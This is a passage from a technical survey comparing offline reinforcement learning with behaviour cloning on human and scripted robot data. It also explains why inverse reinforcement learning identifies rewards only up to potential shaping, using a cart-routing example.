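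The usual remedy is to assume Bellman completeness, meaning that a Bellman update of any function the network can represent gives another function it can represent. This assumption is hard to check, and adding a single function to the set of representable functions can make it false. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) points out, a richer set may violate the assumption more severely, so a larger network is not automatically safer.

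Tasks in which each action always has the same result are easier. For these, good coverage of every policy and a set of functions that includes Q\* are enough, because one recorded step shows exactly what an action does. The cart task meets this condition, but medical treatment doesn't, because the same treatment can help one patient and fail another with the same recorded symptoms.

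## Offline reinforcement learning against cloning on the same data

Offline RL has often done worse than cloning on records of human behaviour, even though it can use the rewards as well as everything that cloning uses. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues asked when a practitioner who has good demonstrations should still prefer offline RL, and answered with two bounds and a set of experiments.

### Two bounds

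Both bounds assume that a whole run can earn at most 1, as when it simply succeeds or fails. The task has S states and an effective horizon of H steps, and the record contains N steps. C\*, the coverage measure, is 1 when the record comes from the best policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected shortfall from the best policy is at most:

- **Cloning:** (C\* − 1)·H/2 + S·H/N
- **Pessimistic offline RL:** √(C\*·S·H/N) + C\*·S·H/N

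The term (C\* − 1)·H/2 comes from copying people who did not act as the best policy would. It does not contain N, so more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. The term S·H/N comes from states missing from the data, where the clone in this analysis picks an action at random. The whole offline RL bound shrinks as the amount of data grows, whatever the value of C\*.

With 100 states, a horizon of 100 and a million recorded steps, the bounds are as follows.

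| C\* | Cloning | Offline RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1.002 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 2 | above 1, so no guarantee | 0.16 |

Cloning has the better guarantee only when the data are almost exactly what the best policy would have produced. The guarantees are upper limits, so the table does not show which method will do better on a given task.

For these tasks, the offline RL bound grows with the horizon as slowly as Rashidinejad and colleagues had expected from a penalty based on how much an action's results vary.

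When C\* is exactly 1, no method can improve on cloning in general. Kumar and colleagues proved that for any learner there is a task, with a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, where the shortfall is at least of order S·H/N. Cloning matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. All of its loss comes from states missing from the data, and because the data has no rewards for those states either, offline RL has no extra information about them. Doing better would require a further assumption about how behaviour in recorded states carries over to new ones.

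### Conditions that favour offline RL

Human records rarely have a C\* of exactly 1, because people make mistakes and starting states change. Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of new starting states in small grid worlds. Cloning did best when the data came from the best policy and the starting states stayed the same, but offline RL did much better when the starting states changed.

Offline RL can also benefit when a task has few critical states, where only a few actions are good enough. Many movements will bring a robot's gripper closer to a cup, but once the gripper starts to close, a small error can knock the cup over. In a run of H steps, a state is non-critical if it has a large set of actions whose Q-values are within ε/H of the best one, while all other actions are clearly worse. Picking any action from this set at every non-critical state lowers the expected total reward by at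 most about ε over the run. Offline RL can quickly learn from rewards which actions belong to the set, whereas a clone has to reproduce how often people chose each of them.

Kumar and colleagues proved that a form of offline RL that stays near the recorded actions does at least as well as cloning, up to constants, if critical states make up at most 1/H of the steps, or about one per run of H steps. The proof also requires the data to contain every action in every state a minimum number of times. Data from skilled people does not meet this requirement, so the theorem supports the intuition but does not cover the usual human dataset.

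Kumar and colleagues compared offline RL on noisy data, from a demonstrator who sometimes goes off course and recovers, with cloning on the same amount of expert data. If the noisy data include enough examples of every step that the best policy takes with non-negligible frequency, their bound for offline RL grows with the square root of the horizon, √H, while the bound for cloning grows with H. The choice of constants that gives the √H rate also makes the bound larger than 1, the maximum return of a run, so the bound describes growth with the horizon but does not guarantee a good policy.

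Filtered cloning does not fully close this gap. Removing poor runs can lower C\*, but it leaves less data, and the bound still grows in proportion to H. One-step improvement uses all the data. However, Kumar and colleagues proved that it can fall further behind repeated improvement as the horizon grows, especially when the recorded behaviour is poor and good runs have to be stitched together.

### Scripted and human data give different results

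Kumar and colleagues then compared cloning with CQL, which lowers the values of unrecorded actions, on larger simulated tasks. They trained both on the same expert data and ran CQL without tuning and with tuning that used only the fixed data. Extremely negative learned Q-values suggested overfitting, so in those cases they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. When the values were stable, they used a different regulariser that let the network fit more detail. They reported cloning's best checkpoint from training, which favours cloning in the comparison.

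The table gives the results in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Source of the expert data | Task | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Robot arm: pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 |
| Script | Robot arm: close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 |
| Script | Robot arm: open, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 |
| Script | Medium maze | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 |
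| Script | Medium maze, varied starting states | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 |
| People | Hammer | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| People | Door | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 |
| People | Pen | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 |
| People | Relocate | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The human data come from Adroit, a group of tasks in the D4RL benchmark in which a simulated robot hand uses a hammer, opens a door, turns a pen or moves a ball. Averaged over the four tasks, cloning scored 57.6, untuned CQL 49.2 and tuned CQL 57.8, so tuning brought CQL level with cloning. The differences on individual tasks were within the variation between training runs, which was 5 to 9 points for hammer, door and pen. In earlier work on the same tasks, the D4RL results favoured offline RL and a later study favoured cloning, possibly because the two teams tuned their methods differently.

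On the scripted robot-arm tasks, tuned CQL clearly beat cloning, but changing the data produced a much larger gain. When Kumar and colleagues trained CQL on noisy runs, including failed attempts by the script, instead of the same amount of expert data, success rose to 85.7% on the first task in the table and to 90.3% and 92.4% on the other two robot-arm tasks. On the first task, cloning on expert data scored 14.5%. Switching to tuned CQL on the same expert runs adds 9 points, and then switching to noisy runs adds another 62. Only the 9 points are relevant to someone who has a fixed set of expert runs.

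### Robomimic's comparison of people and machines

The largest early comparison on human data is the 2021 study that introduced Robomimic, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. It used three sources of data:

- **One skilled operator**, who recorded 200 demonstrations per task.
- **Six operators of varying skill**, two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, who each recorded 50 demonstrations per task.
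- **A reinforcement learning program**, which the researchers saved at regular points during its training. Each saved version produced 300 runs, so these data mix good and poor behaviour.

The team trained six algorithms on each dataset, with a reward of 1 for completing the task. Three were plain cloning, BCQ and CQL. The fourth was cloning with a recurrent network, which gives the policy a memory of earlier steps. The last two, HBC and IRIS, were hierarchical methods, which choose a nearby goal and then actions to reach it. HBC only imitates, while IRIS also uses learned values to choose among goals. Each score is the best success rate of any checkpoint in simulator trials, averaged over three training runs. Someone with only a fixed dataset could not choose a checkpoint this way.

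The table shows success rates in per cent for policies that received the exact positions of the objects.

| Data and task | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL | HBC | IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, Lift | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 64.0 | 47.3 | 96.0 |
| Program, Can | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 | 40.7 | 48.0 |
| One operator, Can | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| One operator, Square | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 | 82.6 | 78.7 |
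| One operator, Transport | 17.3 | 71.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 48.6 | 41.3 |
| Six operators, Can | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 22.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Six operators, Square | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 | 60.7 | 52.7 |
| Six operators, Transport | 11.3 | 65.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 10.7 |

The Can task, in which the robot moves a drinks can to another bin, gives the clearest comparison because all three data sources cover it and the scores are not so high or low that they hide differences. BCQ beat plain cloning by about 11 points on the program's data, but trailed it by about 7 points on the skilled operator's data and by 23 on the data from six operators. Plain cloning is the fairer comparison because, like BCQ, it has no memory, so memory alone can't explain BCQ's deficit on human data.

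The program also produced more runs than the people did. The researchers could not compare the two sources on harder tasks because the program never learned to solve them. CQL's results are weak evidence about human data in particular, since it also scored only 1.3% on the program's data for Can.

Data of mixed skill should help offline RL, because rewards can separate better behaviour from worse. On Square, where the robot fits a nut over a peg, adding 100 demonstrations from the two inexperienced operators to 100 from the two experienced ones lowered plain cloning's success rate from 58.7% to 46.7%. BCQ's fell further, from 32.0% to 15.3%, while the rate for cloning with memory rose from 66.0% to 73.3%.

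In an even simpler test, one operator recorded two runs of Can from each of 100 starting positions, placing the can correctly in one and throwing it out of the bin in the other. Half the runs were failures, so an offline learner should be able to learn which actions to avoid. Plain cloning succeeded in 64.0% of trials, BCQ in 44.7% and CQL in 6.0%. IRIS did best at 75.3%, ahead of cloning with memory at 70.0%. The researchers suggested combining value learning with memory.

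### What changed after 2022

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, compared different ways of learning values and different ways of turning them into a policy. They found that how the values were turned into a policy often mattered more than how they were learned, although researchers had usually blamed poor results on the Q-values. Weighting recorded actions by their advantage, as IQL does, made poorer use of the learned values than directly adjusting the policy's action towards a higher Q-value while keeping it near the data, as TD3+BC does. They also found that policies often acted well in recorded states but badly in the new states they reached in use. Data with wider coverage helped with this, even when the recorded behaviour was worse.

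Much of the newer work uses OGBench, a 2024 benchmark with simulated mazes, puzzles and robot-arm tasks. Its datasets are synthetic, so results on it cannot establish how offline RL compares with cloning on human data. In *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026), Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues used Robomimic's data from six operators to check whether their OGBench findings also held for human demonstrations. Their experiments study trained policies that continue to learn from new trials.

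Long horizons were another obstacle. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) trained offline methods on simulated datasets up to 1,000 times the usual size. Several methods stopped improving long before they solved the tasks, but did better when the researchers shortened the horizon, for example by letting each value update span several steps or by having one policy set nearby goals for another.

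Treating a chunk of actions as a single decision has a similar effect. A reward at the end of a 320-step run has to pass through 320 updates to affect the value of the first action, but only 10 if each decision covers 32 steps. Each update can add error, so using fewer updates limits how much error can build up.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) combined chunks with IQL in *RoMAN-Flow* and tested this on Robomimic's six-operator data. Their policy is a normalizing flow, a network that turns noise into an action through reversible steps. This reversibility lets the program calculate the exact probability of any recorded chunk and raise it in proportion to the chunk's advantage weight. They first trained the policy by cloning, then continued training on the same fixed data with the advantage weights. They compared their method with SERNF, an earlier method that uses a simpler flow and TD3+BC.

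| Method | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoMAN-Flow, cloning | 100 | 97 | 80 |
| RoMAN-Flow, offline RL | 100 | 96 | 85 |
| SERNF, cloning | 79 | 96 | 61 |
| SERNF, offline RL | 91 | 96 | 68 |

Offline RL no longer does far worse than cloning on this kind of data. In the 2021 study, BCQ scored 17.3% on Square when it learned from camera images, while cloning with memory scored 76.7%. RoMAN-Flow beat its own clone by 5 points, but that lead is modest given that each had a standard deviation of 3 points between training runs. Wang and colleagues' tables also don't include a policy trained for longer with cloning alone, so part of the gain may come from the extra training.

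Their results on a real robot were more striking. Over four tasks with laboratory glassware and other small objects, average success rose from 57.3% to 81.5% without new trials. Most of the gain came from picking up a beaker, where success rose from 36% to 100%. The team deliberately started each object outside the area that the demonstrations covered. Kumar and colleagues had named changed starting states as one of the conditions where they expected offline RL to do better, but a single experiment can't show that the changed starts caused the improvement.

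### Robots that also learn from their own runs

The largest recent improvements over cloning in robotics come from systems that start with human demonstrations and then collect more data. Some of these systems use offline algorithms, so readers can mistake their results for evidence about learning from fixed data.

Q-Planning, the method in *Beyond Imitation* (Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), separates the two sources of improvement. It keeps a large cloned policy fixed. At each decision, the policy generates 32 or 64 chunks of actions, a separate Q-network scores them, and the robot executes their average, weighted by exp(Q). The Q-network trains first on the same successful demonstrations as the policy, and later on the robot's own successes and failures.

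| Tasks | Cloning | With values from the demonstrations | After the robot's own runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, mean of five benchmarks | 92.1% | 93.4% | 97.6% |
| Real robot, stacking cups | 40% | 65% | 90% |
| Real robot, putting a card into a wallet | 25% | 40% | 80% |

In simulation, 1.3 points of the 5.5-point gain came from the demonstrations alone. The remaining 4.2 points required ten rounds of 100 new runs per task. On the real robot, the demonstrations accounted for half of the gain for cups and about a quarter for the wallet. These gains from the demonstrations are uncertain because each success rate comes from 20 trials. The rise from 25% to 40% represents three more successes.

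The weighting is also mild. The Q-values lie between 0 and 1, so the best proposal can have at most 2.7 times the weight of the worst, and the executed chunk stays fairly close to a plain average. The team's main comparison does not include a plain average, so averaging alone might account for some of the improvement before the new runs.

Failures were important in the later rounds. When the team instead continued cloning on the robot's successful runs alone, success reached only 55% for cups and 30% for the wallet. This is good evidence for using values when a dataset contains many failures by a similar policy, which a set of successful human demonstrations does not.

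π\*0.6, from the company Physical Intelligence, uses values in a different way. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, trained a network to predict how many steps remain until success. An action counts as positive if it improves on this prediction by more than a set threshold. The policy trains on all actions together with their labels, and in use it receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went with better progress.

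The company first applied this method to tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. For each new task, it trained the policy further on carefully collected demonstrations of that task before collecting the robot's own attempts. During this further training, the team marked every action as positive, which amounts to ordinary cloning, because doing so worked slightly better than using the value network's labels.

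Amin and colleagues report that the policy trained in both demonstration stages did better than one trained only by cloning, so values learned from a large and varied collection of data may still be useful. But their main result, more than twice as many successful espressos and folded garments per hour, is a further improvement over that policy and came entirely from adding data collected on the robot.

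The robot made 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts in each of two rounds, without human corrections, and the number of garments it folded per hour rose by about 50%. For box assembly, each round used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with human corrections. The rate fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. The team treated every human correction as a good action, whatever the value network predicted. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the approach for a humanoid robot in shops, again using the robot's own runs and an operator's corrections.

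A training stage called offline can still depend on new data. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained robots on eight real tasks, including pouring, folding towels and making orange juice. The better of two cloning baselines succeeded 67.8% of the time on average. A stage called "iterative offline RL" raised this to 91.8%, and a short period of online reinforcement learning raised it to 100%, or 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials. The iterative stage is offline only in that training happens between batches of data collection. The robot keeps adding its own runs to the dataset, and a person marks the successes, so the 24-point gain does not show how well the robots could have done with the original demonstrations alone.

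### Why human demonstrations may suit offline RL badly

Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, argue that offline RL is better suited to large datasets of mixed quality than to the curated sets of successful demonstrations common in robotics. Their method improves on cloning by running the robot for one or two more hours.

One reason is the lack of failures in the data. If every recorded run succeeds and earns a reward of 1 at the end, the runs' discounted returns differ only by how quickly they finish. Offline RL can learn to prefer faster actions, which may be enough to improve on slow operators, but it has no examples of actions that ruin a run.

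Human data can include failures if the people collecting the data keep them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, recorded experts and novices operating a two-armed robot, and labelled every step +1 in successful runs and −1 in failed ones. They then used CQL to estimate when an operator was about to fail, so that the controls could gently push back. But keeping failures does not guarantee a good policy, since BCQ and CQL both did worse than cloning on Robomimic's paired successes and failures.

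Narrow coverage is a separate problem. When a dataset contains few alternative actions in each state, a policy that relies on the Q-network's estimates for other actions may choose ones the data don't cover, but discounting those estimates leaves the policy close to cloning. In the paired Can data, the operator's deliberate throws added one kind of mistake but probably showed little about the small gripping and placing errors that a learned policy makes. This could explain why the data still did not help, even though half of the demonstrations were failures.

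The effect of sparse rewards is less clear. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, they help on long tasks because one mistake can lose at most 1 point in total, but this assumption improves the bounds for both cloning and offline RL. In practice, offline RL also has to pass a single reward at the end back through many uncertain updates, which cloning does not.

Kumar and colleagues reply that careless tuning and poor choices of data account for much of offline RL's poor performance. Their own results support both claims, but to different degrees. On the human Adroit data, tuning was enough for offline RL to match cloning. The largest gain came from replacing expert runs with noisy ones, which someone with a fixed human dataset can do only if it already contains noisy runs. RoMAN-Flow's results suggest that better policies and longer action chunks can now give offline RL a small lead over cloning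 on mixed human data.

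## Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

Inferring rewards from human behaviour is difficult mainly because any behaviour fits many different reward functions, and observing more of the same behaviour does not narrow them down. Some of these reward functions make a program behave very badly when conditions change.

The simplest example is a reward of zero for every action in every state. Everything a person could do then earns the same total, so whatever they did was optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell use a set of inequalities to state when the observed behaviour is optimal. In every state, switching to another action once and then returning to the observed policy must not raise the expected total reward. A reward of zero satisfies these inequalities for any policy (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

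*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes another uninformative solution, which gives a positive reward to the person's usual action in each state and zero to every other action. Under this reward, the person simply wanted to do what they did. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed policy better than its alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but it is a rule of thumb, because the margin under the person's real reward may have been small.

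### The maximum-entropy model

People who sometimes take the worse action reveal more about their rewards than people who never do, because how often they take it depends on how much worse it is. Maximum-entropy inverse RL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008 and refined in 2010, uses this. In this model, a person receives a bonus for varied behaviour in each state, equal to the entropy of the policy, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s). The bonus is 0 for someone who always takes the same action and 0.69 for someone who chooses between two actions with equal probability.

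With this bonus, the best policy follows the softmax rule:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

V(s) is the expected total of rewards and bonuses from state s onwards. The sum covers all available actions.

In one version of the cart example, operators at the junction J choose only between left, with a true reward of 1, and right, with a reward of 0. Both turns end the run, and the only action at a dock is forward. At J, V is log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31, so the operators turn left with probability exp(1 − 1.31), or 73%. If the reward were zero everywhere, they would turn left with probability 50%, so a large enough record of their choices rules that reward out.

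To fit a reward, a program searches for the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. The reward is often a weighted sum of features, such as driving time and the number of lane changes. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) derives the direction in which to adjust each weight, which is the feature's average total in the recorded runs minus the average total the model predicts. If drivers averaged three lane changes per trip and the model predicts five, the program lowers the weight on lane changes. It stops when the totals match, which researchers call feature matching.

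In the cart example, the only feature is a left turn, with weight θ. If operators turned left in 73 of 100 runs, the adjustment at θ = 0 is 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23, so θ rises. The predicted and observed totals match at θ = 0.99, close to the true value of 1.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare feature matching with directly maximising the probability of the recorded actions. The two methods are equivalent when each action always has the same result. When results vary, they agree given unlimited data but can differ on a finite record, because chance affects the recorded feature totals. Feature matching then has a practical advantage because its loss has no false minima, while the direct method's loss may have some.

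The researchers also prove that the squared error in the weights, measured by its effect on the loss, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of runs. The guarantee does not cover changes in the weights that leave behaviour the same, because those changes have no effect on the loss.

Ziebart's 2008 version gave each complete run a probability proportional to exp(total reward) multiplied by the probabilities of the transitions along it. When outcomes are random, its predictions differ from those of the softmax rule. Suppose a gamble earns 3 in 10% of runs and 0 otherwise, and a safe action earns 0.5. The softmax rule uses the average rewards, 0.3 and 0.5, and predicts that people gamble 45% of the time. The 2008 formula predicts 64%, because exp(3) gives the lucky outcome a large weight. Cao and colleagues argue that the 2008 formula, interpreted one step at a time, also implies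 that people are short-sighted, choosing by immediate reward as if every state had the same value. The 2010 version uses the softmax rule and avoids both problems.

### The same model in economics

Dynamic discrete choice models in economics use random shocks that only the decision maker sees, instead of a bonus for variety. For example, an operator who usually prefers left might go right after seeing a lorry blocking the road that day. Rust's 1987 study used such a model to explain when a bus company replaced its engines.

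The shocks follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Kang's proof that the two models predict the same choices uses two properties of this distribution. First, if a person adds an independent shock to each Q-value and takes the action with the highest sum, the probability of each action follows the softmax rule. Second, if the shocks have a mean of zero, the average of that highest sum is log Σ exp Q(s, a), which is V(s).

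At J, the average value of the better option, including its shock, is therefore 1.31. In the machine-learning version, the average reward is 0.73 and the entropy bonus is 0.58, which also add up to 1.31. Both versions have the same V in every state, so they also have the same Q-values and predicted choices. The economists' results on what can be inferred from behaviour therefore apply to maximum-entropy inverse RL too.

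### The shaping theorem

The central result is that behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, with 0 for the end of a run. Shaping changes the reward to:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)]

Two rewards produce the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. An analyst who knows the transitions, the discount factor and the exact probability of every action therefore still can't tell which of these rewards produced the behaviour. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and Cao and colleagues proved it for the maximum-entropy model. Papers differ in the sign they give the potential.

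Adding Φ(s) to the Q-value of every action in state s also raises V(s) by Φ(s), so Q − V and the policy stay the same. Substituting the new values into the recursion for Q gives the shaped reward above, so shaping never changes the policy.

Conversely, suppose two rewards, r₁ and r₂, produce the same policy. Then Q₁ − V₁ = Q₂ − V₂ for every action, because both equal log π. Therefore Q₁ − Q₂ = V₁ − V₂, which depends only on the state and can be written Φ(s). Each reward is Q − γ · E[V(s′)], so the two differ by Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)], which is potential shaping.

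Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With 1,000 states and four actions in each, there are 4,000 unknown rewards. The four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy gives only three independent numbers per state, or 3,000 in all, which leaves one number per state free.

For the cart, take a discount factor of 0.9 and a potential of 2 at J and 0 everywhere else.

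| Action | True reward | Shaped reward | True Q-value | Shaped Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward, at a dock | 0 | −1.8 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| left, at J | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| right, at J | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Left is still worth 1 more than right, so operators with either reward turn left 73% of the time. A complete run that ends in a delivery also earns the same from the dock under either reward, because −1.8 + 0.9 × 3 = 0.9 × 1. Nobody can tell from recorded runs which reward is the real one, however many runs there are.

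### When the road changes

Suppose builders reroute the right-hand road so that it leads back to J. A program that maximises the true reward turns left at once and earns 1, since circling earns nothing and delays the delivery. A program that maximises the shaped reward gets 3 for turning left or 2 for every lap. Circling forever is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20, so this program never delivers the parcel.

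The shaped reward fails because its value for "right" is correct only for the old road. If the analyst knew the potential, they could recalculate this value for the new road as 0 + 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2. Circling forever would then be worth 2, which is less than the 3 for turning left. But the analyst does not know the potential, because inferring it is the same problem as inferring the true reward.

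This trouble comes from changes in where actions lead. If the builders close the left-hand road, or the council charges a known toll on it, every remaining action still leads where it did before, so the two rewards still differ by potential shaping and predict the same choices.

### What removes the ambiguity

Economists usually narrow down the possible rewards by fixing the reward of one action in each state, called an anchor action. In Rust's study, the anchor action was replacing the engine, whose cost was part of the model. For the cart, suppose the analyst knows that "right" earns 0. Operators turn right 27% of the time, so V at J is 0 − log 0.27 = 1.31, and the Q-value of "left" is 1.31 + log 0.73 = 1. The run ends after the turn, so the reward of "left" is also 1. If the anchor action leads to further states, the same reasoning gives one equation per state, and Kang shows that these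 equations have a single solution.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. This is true for behaviour in the original task, but a wrong anchor has the same effect as a potential. An analyst who mistakenly set "right" to 2 would infer a reward of 3 for "left" and send the cart round in circles on the new road.

Observing behaviour in environments with different transitions can separate immediate rewards from future ones. Suppose the right-hand road now leads back to J and the operators keep driving. With the true reward, the softmax model predicts that they turn left on only 22% of passes, because it adds a bonus for every further choice, which makes circling more likely. With the shaped reward, they would almost never turn left. Observing 22% therefore rules out the shaped reward and, together with the original 73%, fixes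 the reward for "left" at exactly 1.

Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. In the cart example, the end of the run fixes the constant as well. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that two environments fail to determine the reward this way when one potential in the first and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same false one. For example, a second junction layout in which both turns still end the run would add no information about the potential at J.

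The method also assumes that people have the same reward in both environments, and the analyst must know the transitions and discount factor for each. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. Near the end of a task, a person has little future to consider, so comparing early and late choices in the same state can separate the two kinds of reward. Cao and colleagues prove that this works if the reward stays constant over time, the analyst knows the final reward, and the available actions lead to paths that vary enough. The comparison does not help with the cart, because the cart reaches J only once per run.

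An analyst might assume that the reward depends only on the state, so that operators care where the cart is, not which action they take. This assumption excludes many shaped rewards, but not the one in the example. A reward of 2 for being at J and −1.8 for being at a dock depends only on the state. Combined with a suitable reward at the customer's door, it predicts the same behaviour as before and still makes circling worth 20.

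The assumption works only if the states are suitably connected. Two states are linked if a person can reach either of them in one step from the same state, and links can form a chain. Cao and colleagues, correcting Fu and colleagues' earlier condition, prove that when each action always has the same result, a state-only reward is determined up to a constant if and only if such chains link all states. At a dock, the cart can only go to J, so operators never choose between J and anywhere else. If operators could also wait in place at every state, and the record included those choices, all the states would be linked.

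The price is that the reward can't include effort, fuel or the discomfort of a medical treatment, unless the state records them.

When people's goals can change during a task, the ambiguity is worse because a different potential can apply at each step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, address this by looking for simple rewards. One of their methods provably finds the reward that changes the fewest times. It starts at the end of the task, extends a constant reward backwards for as long as that reward explains the behaviour, and then starts a new one. Another method looks for a reward made from as few features as possible.

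These methods worked well in small simulated grids whose true rewards were simple. But the behaviour provides no evidence that the true reward is simple, so the result is only as reliable as that assumption.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), tries to learn the reward and the potential separately. It trains a policy together with a classifier, called the discriminator. The policy acts in the environment, and the discriminator learns to tell its steps from the demonstrator's. The policy then trains to make its steps harder to distinguish. The discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator as:

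D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s))

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ · h(s′) − h(s)

Here g is meant to be the reward and h the potential. If training succeeds completely, the policy matches the demonstrator's and the discriminator cannot distinguish the two, so D is ½ everywhere. Then exp f = π, so f = log π(a | s). In the softmax model this is Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage of the action.

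The advantage is a shaped reward with a potential of −V. For the cart, it is −0.31 for "left", −1.31 for "right" and 0 for "forward". As Kang points out, it contains only the demonstrator's choice probabilities, which an analyst could estimate without a discriminator. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that cloning with log-loss is equivalent to a form of inverse RL in which the candidate rewards are log-probabilities of actions. Using the advantage as a reward encourages a program to repeat the demonstrator's actions. If builders swapped the two roads at J, so that "right" led to the customer, the advantage would still favour "left".

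AIRL therefore depends on splitting f correctly into g and h. Kang shows that this works if the true reward and g both depend only on the state, each action always has the same result, the states are linked as described above, and training reaches the exact solution. If g can also depend on the action, any potential can move between g and h without changing f. If an action's result is random, f can take a different value for each next state, but the action has only one advantage, so f may be unable to match it exactly. Requiring f to match the advantage only on average leaves some ambiguity unless the actions lead to varied enough mixtures of next states.

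Fu and colleagues' experiments show that the state-only restriction can help a lot when it suits the task. In random environments with 16 states, state-only AIRL recovered the true reward. When the transitions changed, a policy trained on this reward performed as well as one trained on the true reward. When the reward could also depend on actions, AIRL learned a shaped advantage, and the resulting policy was only slightly better than random.

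In a simulated maze, the researchers moved a wall after learning the reward. State-only AIRL was the one method whose rewards consistently led to policies that reached the goal. The other methods' rewards encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked. In another test, the researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A new policy trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl with the other two legs and scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the original robot scored −59.

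When the environment stayed the same, AIRL scored lower with state-only rewards on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task: 892, compared with 1,840 when rewards could also depend on actions. The demonstrators in all these experiments were trained programs, so the results do not show how well AIRL recovers what people want. AIRL also has to run its policy in the environment or a simulator, so it cannot learn from a fixed record alone.

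### Actions and outcomes missing from the record

The shaping theorem assumes that the analyst knows the probability of every action, but people may never have taken some of them. Suppose operators can also go straight at J, and none did so in 100 visits. The probability of "straight" is then likely to be below 3%, so its Q-value is probably at least 3 lower than that of "left". The Q-value has no lower limit, because a lower value always fits the record better, so without a further assumption the estimate falls towards minus infinity. Even an exact Q-value would not reveal the reward, because the record does not show where "straight" leads.

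Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe what remains unknown about the reward even with unlimited data. A softmax demonstrator eventually tries every action, so only the rewards for unreachable steps are completely unconstrained. A demonstrator who always acts optimally may avoid whole regions of the task, and the rewards there can take almost any values, as long as they do not make entering worthwhile.

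Another ambiguity arises when the reward can depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal chance. Rewards of 1 and 0 for these outcomes predict the same behaviour as rewards of 10 and −9, because both pairs average 0.5. If conditions change so that the action always leads to the second outcome, it is worth 0 under the first pair and −9 under the other.

Skalse and colleagues consider the actions whose transitions change in a new environment. They prove that, for any set of average values for those actions in the new environment, some reward produces those values and still explains the old behaviour perfectly. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state and action removes this ambiguity, but not the ambiguity from potential shaping.

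### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

An analyst may not need to know the true reward. Skalse and colleagues propose checking whether all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. If they do, the ambiguity doesn't matter for that use. The table shows the results of this test for potential shaping when a person follows the softmax rule.

| Use of the inferred reward | Can potential shaping change the answer? |
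|---|---|
| Finding the best policy for the same task | no |
| Predicting the person's choices in the same task | no |
| Predicting choices after a road closes or a known toll begins | no |
| Comparing complete runs from the same starting state | no |
| Comparing complete runs from different starting states | yes, unless their potentials are equal |
| Comparing parts of runs | yes |
| Finding the best policy after actions start to lead elsewhere | yes |

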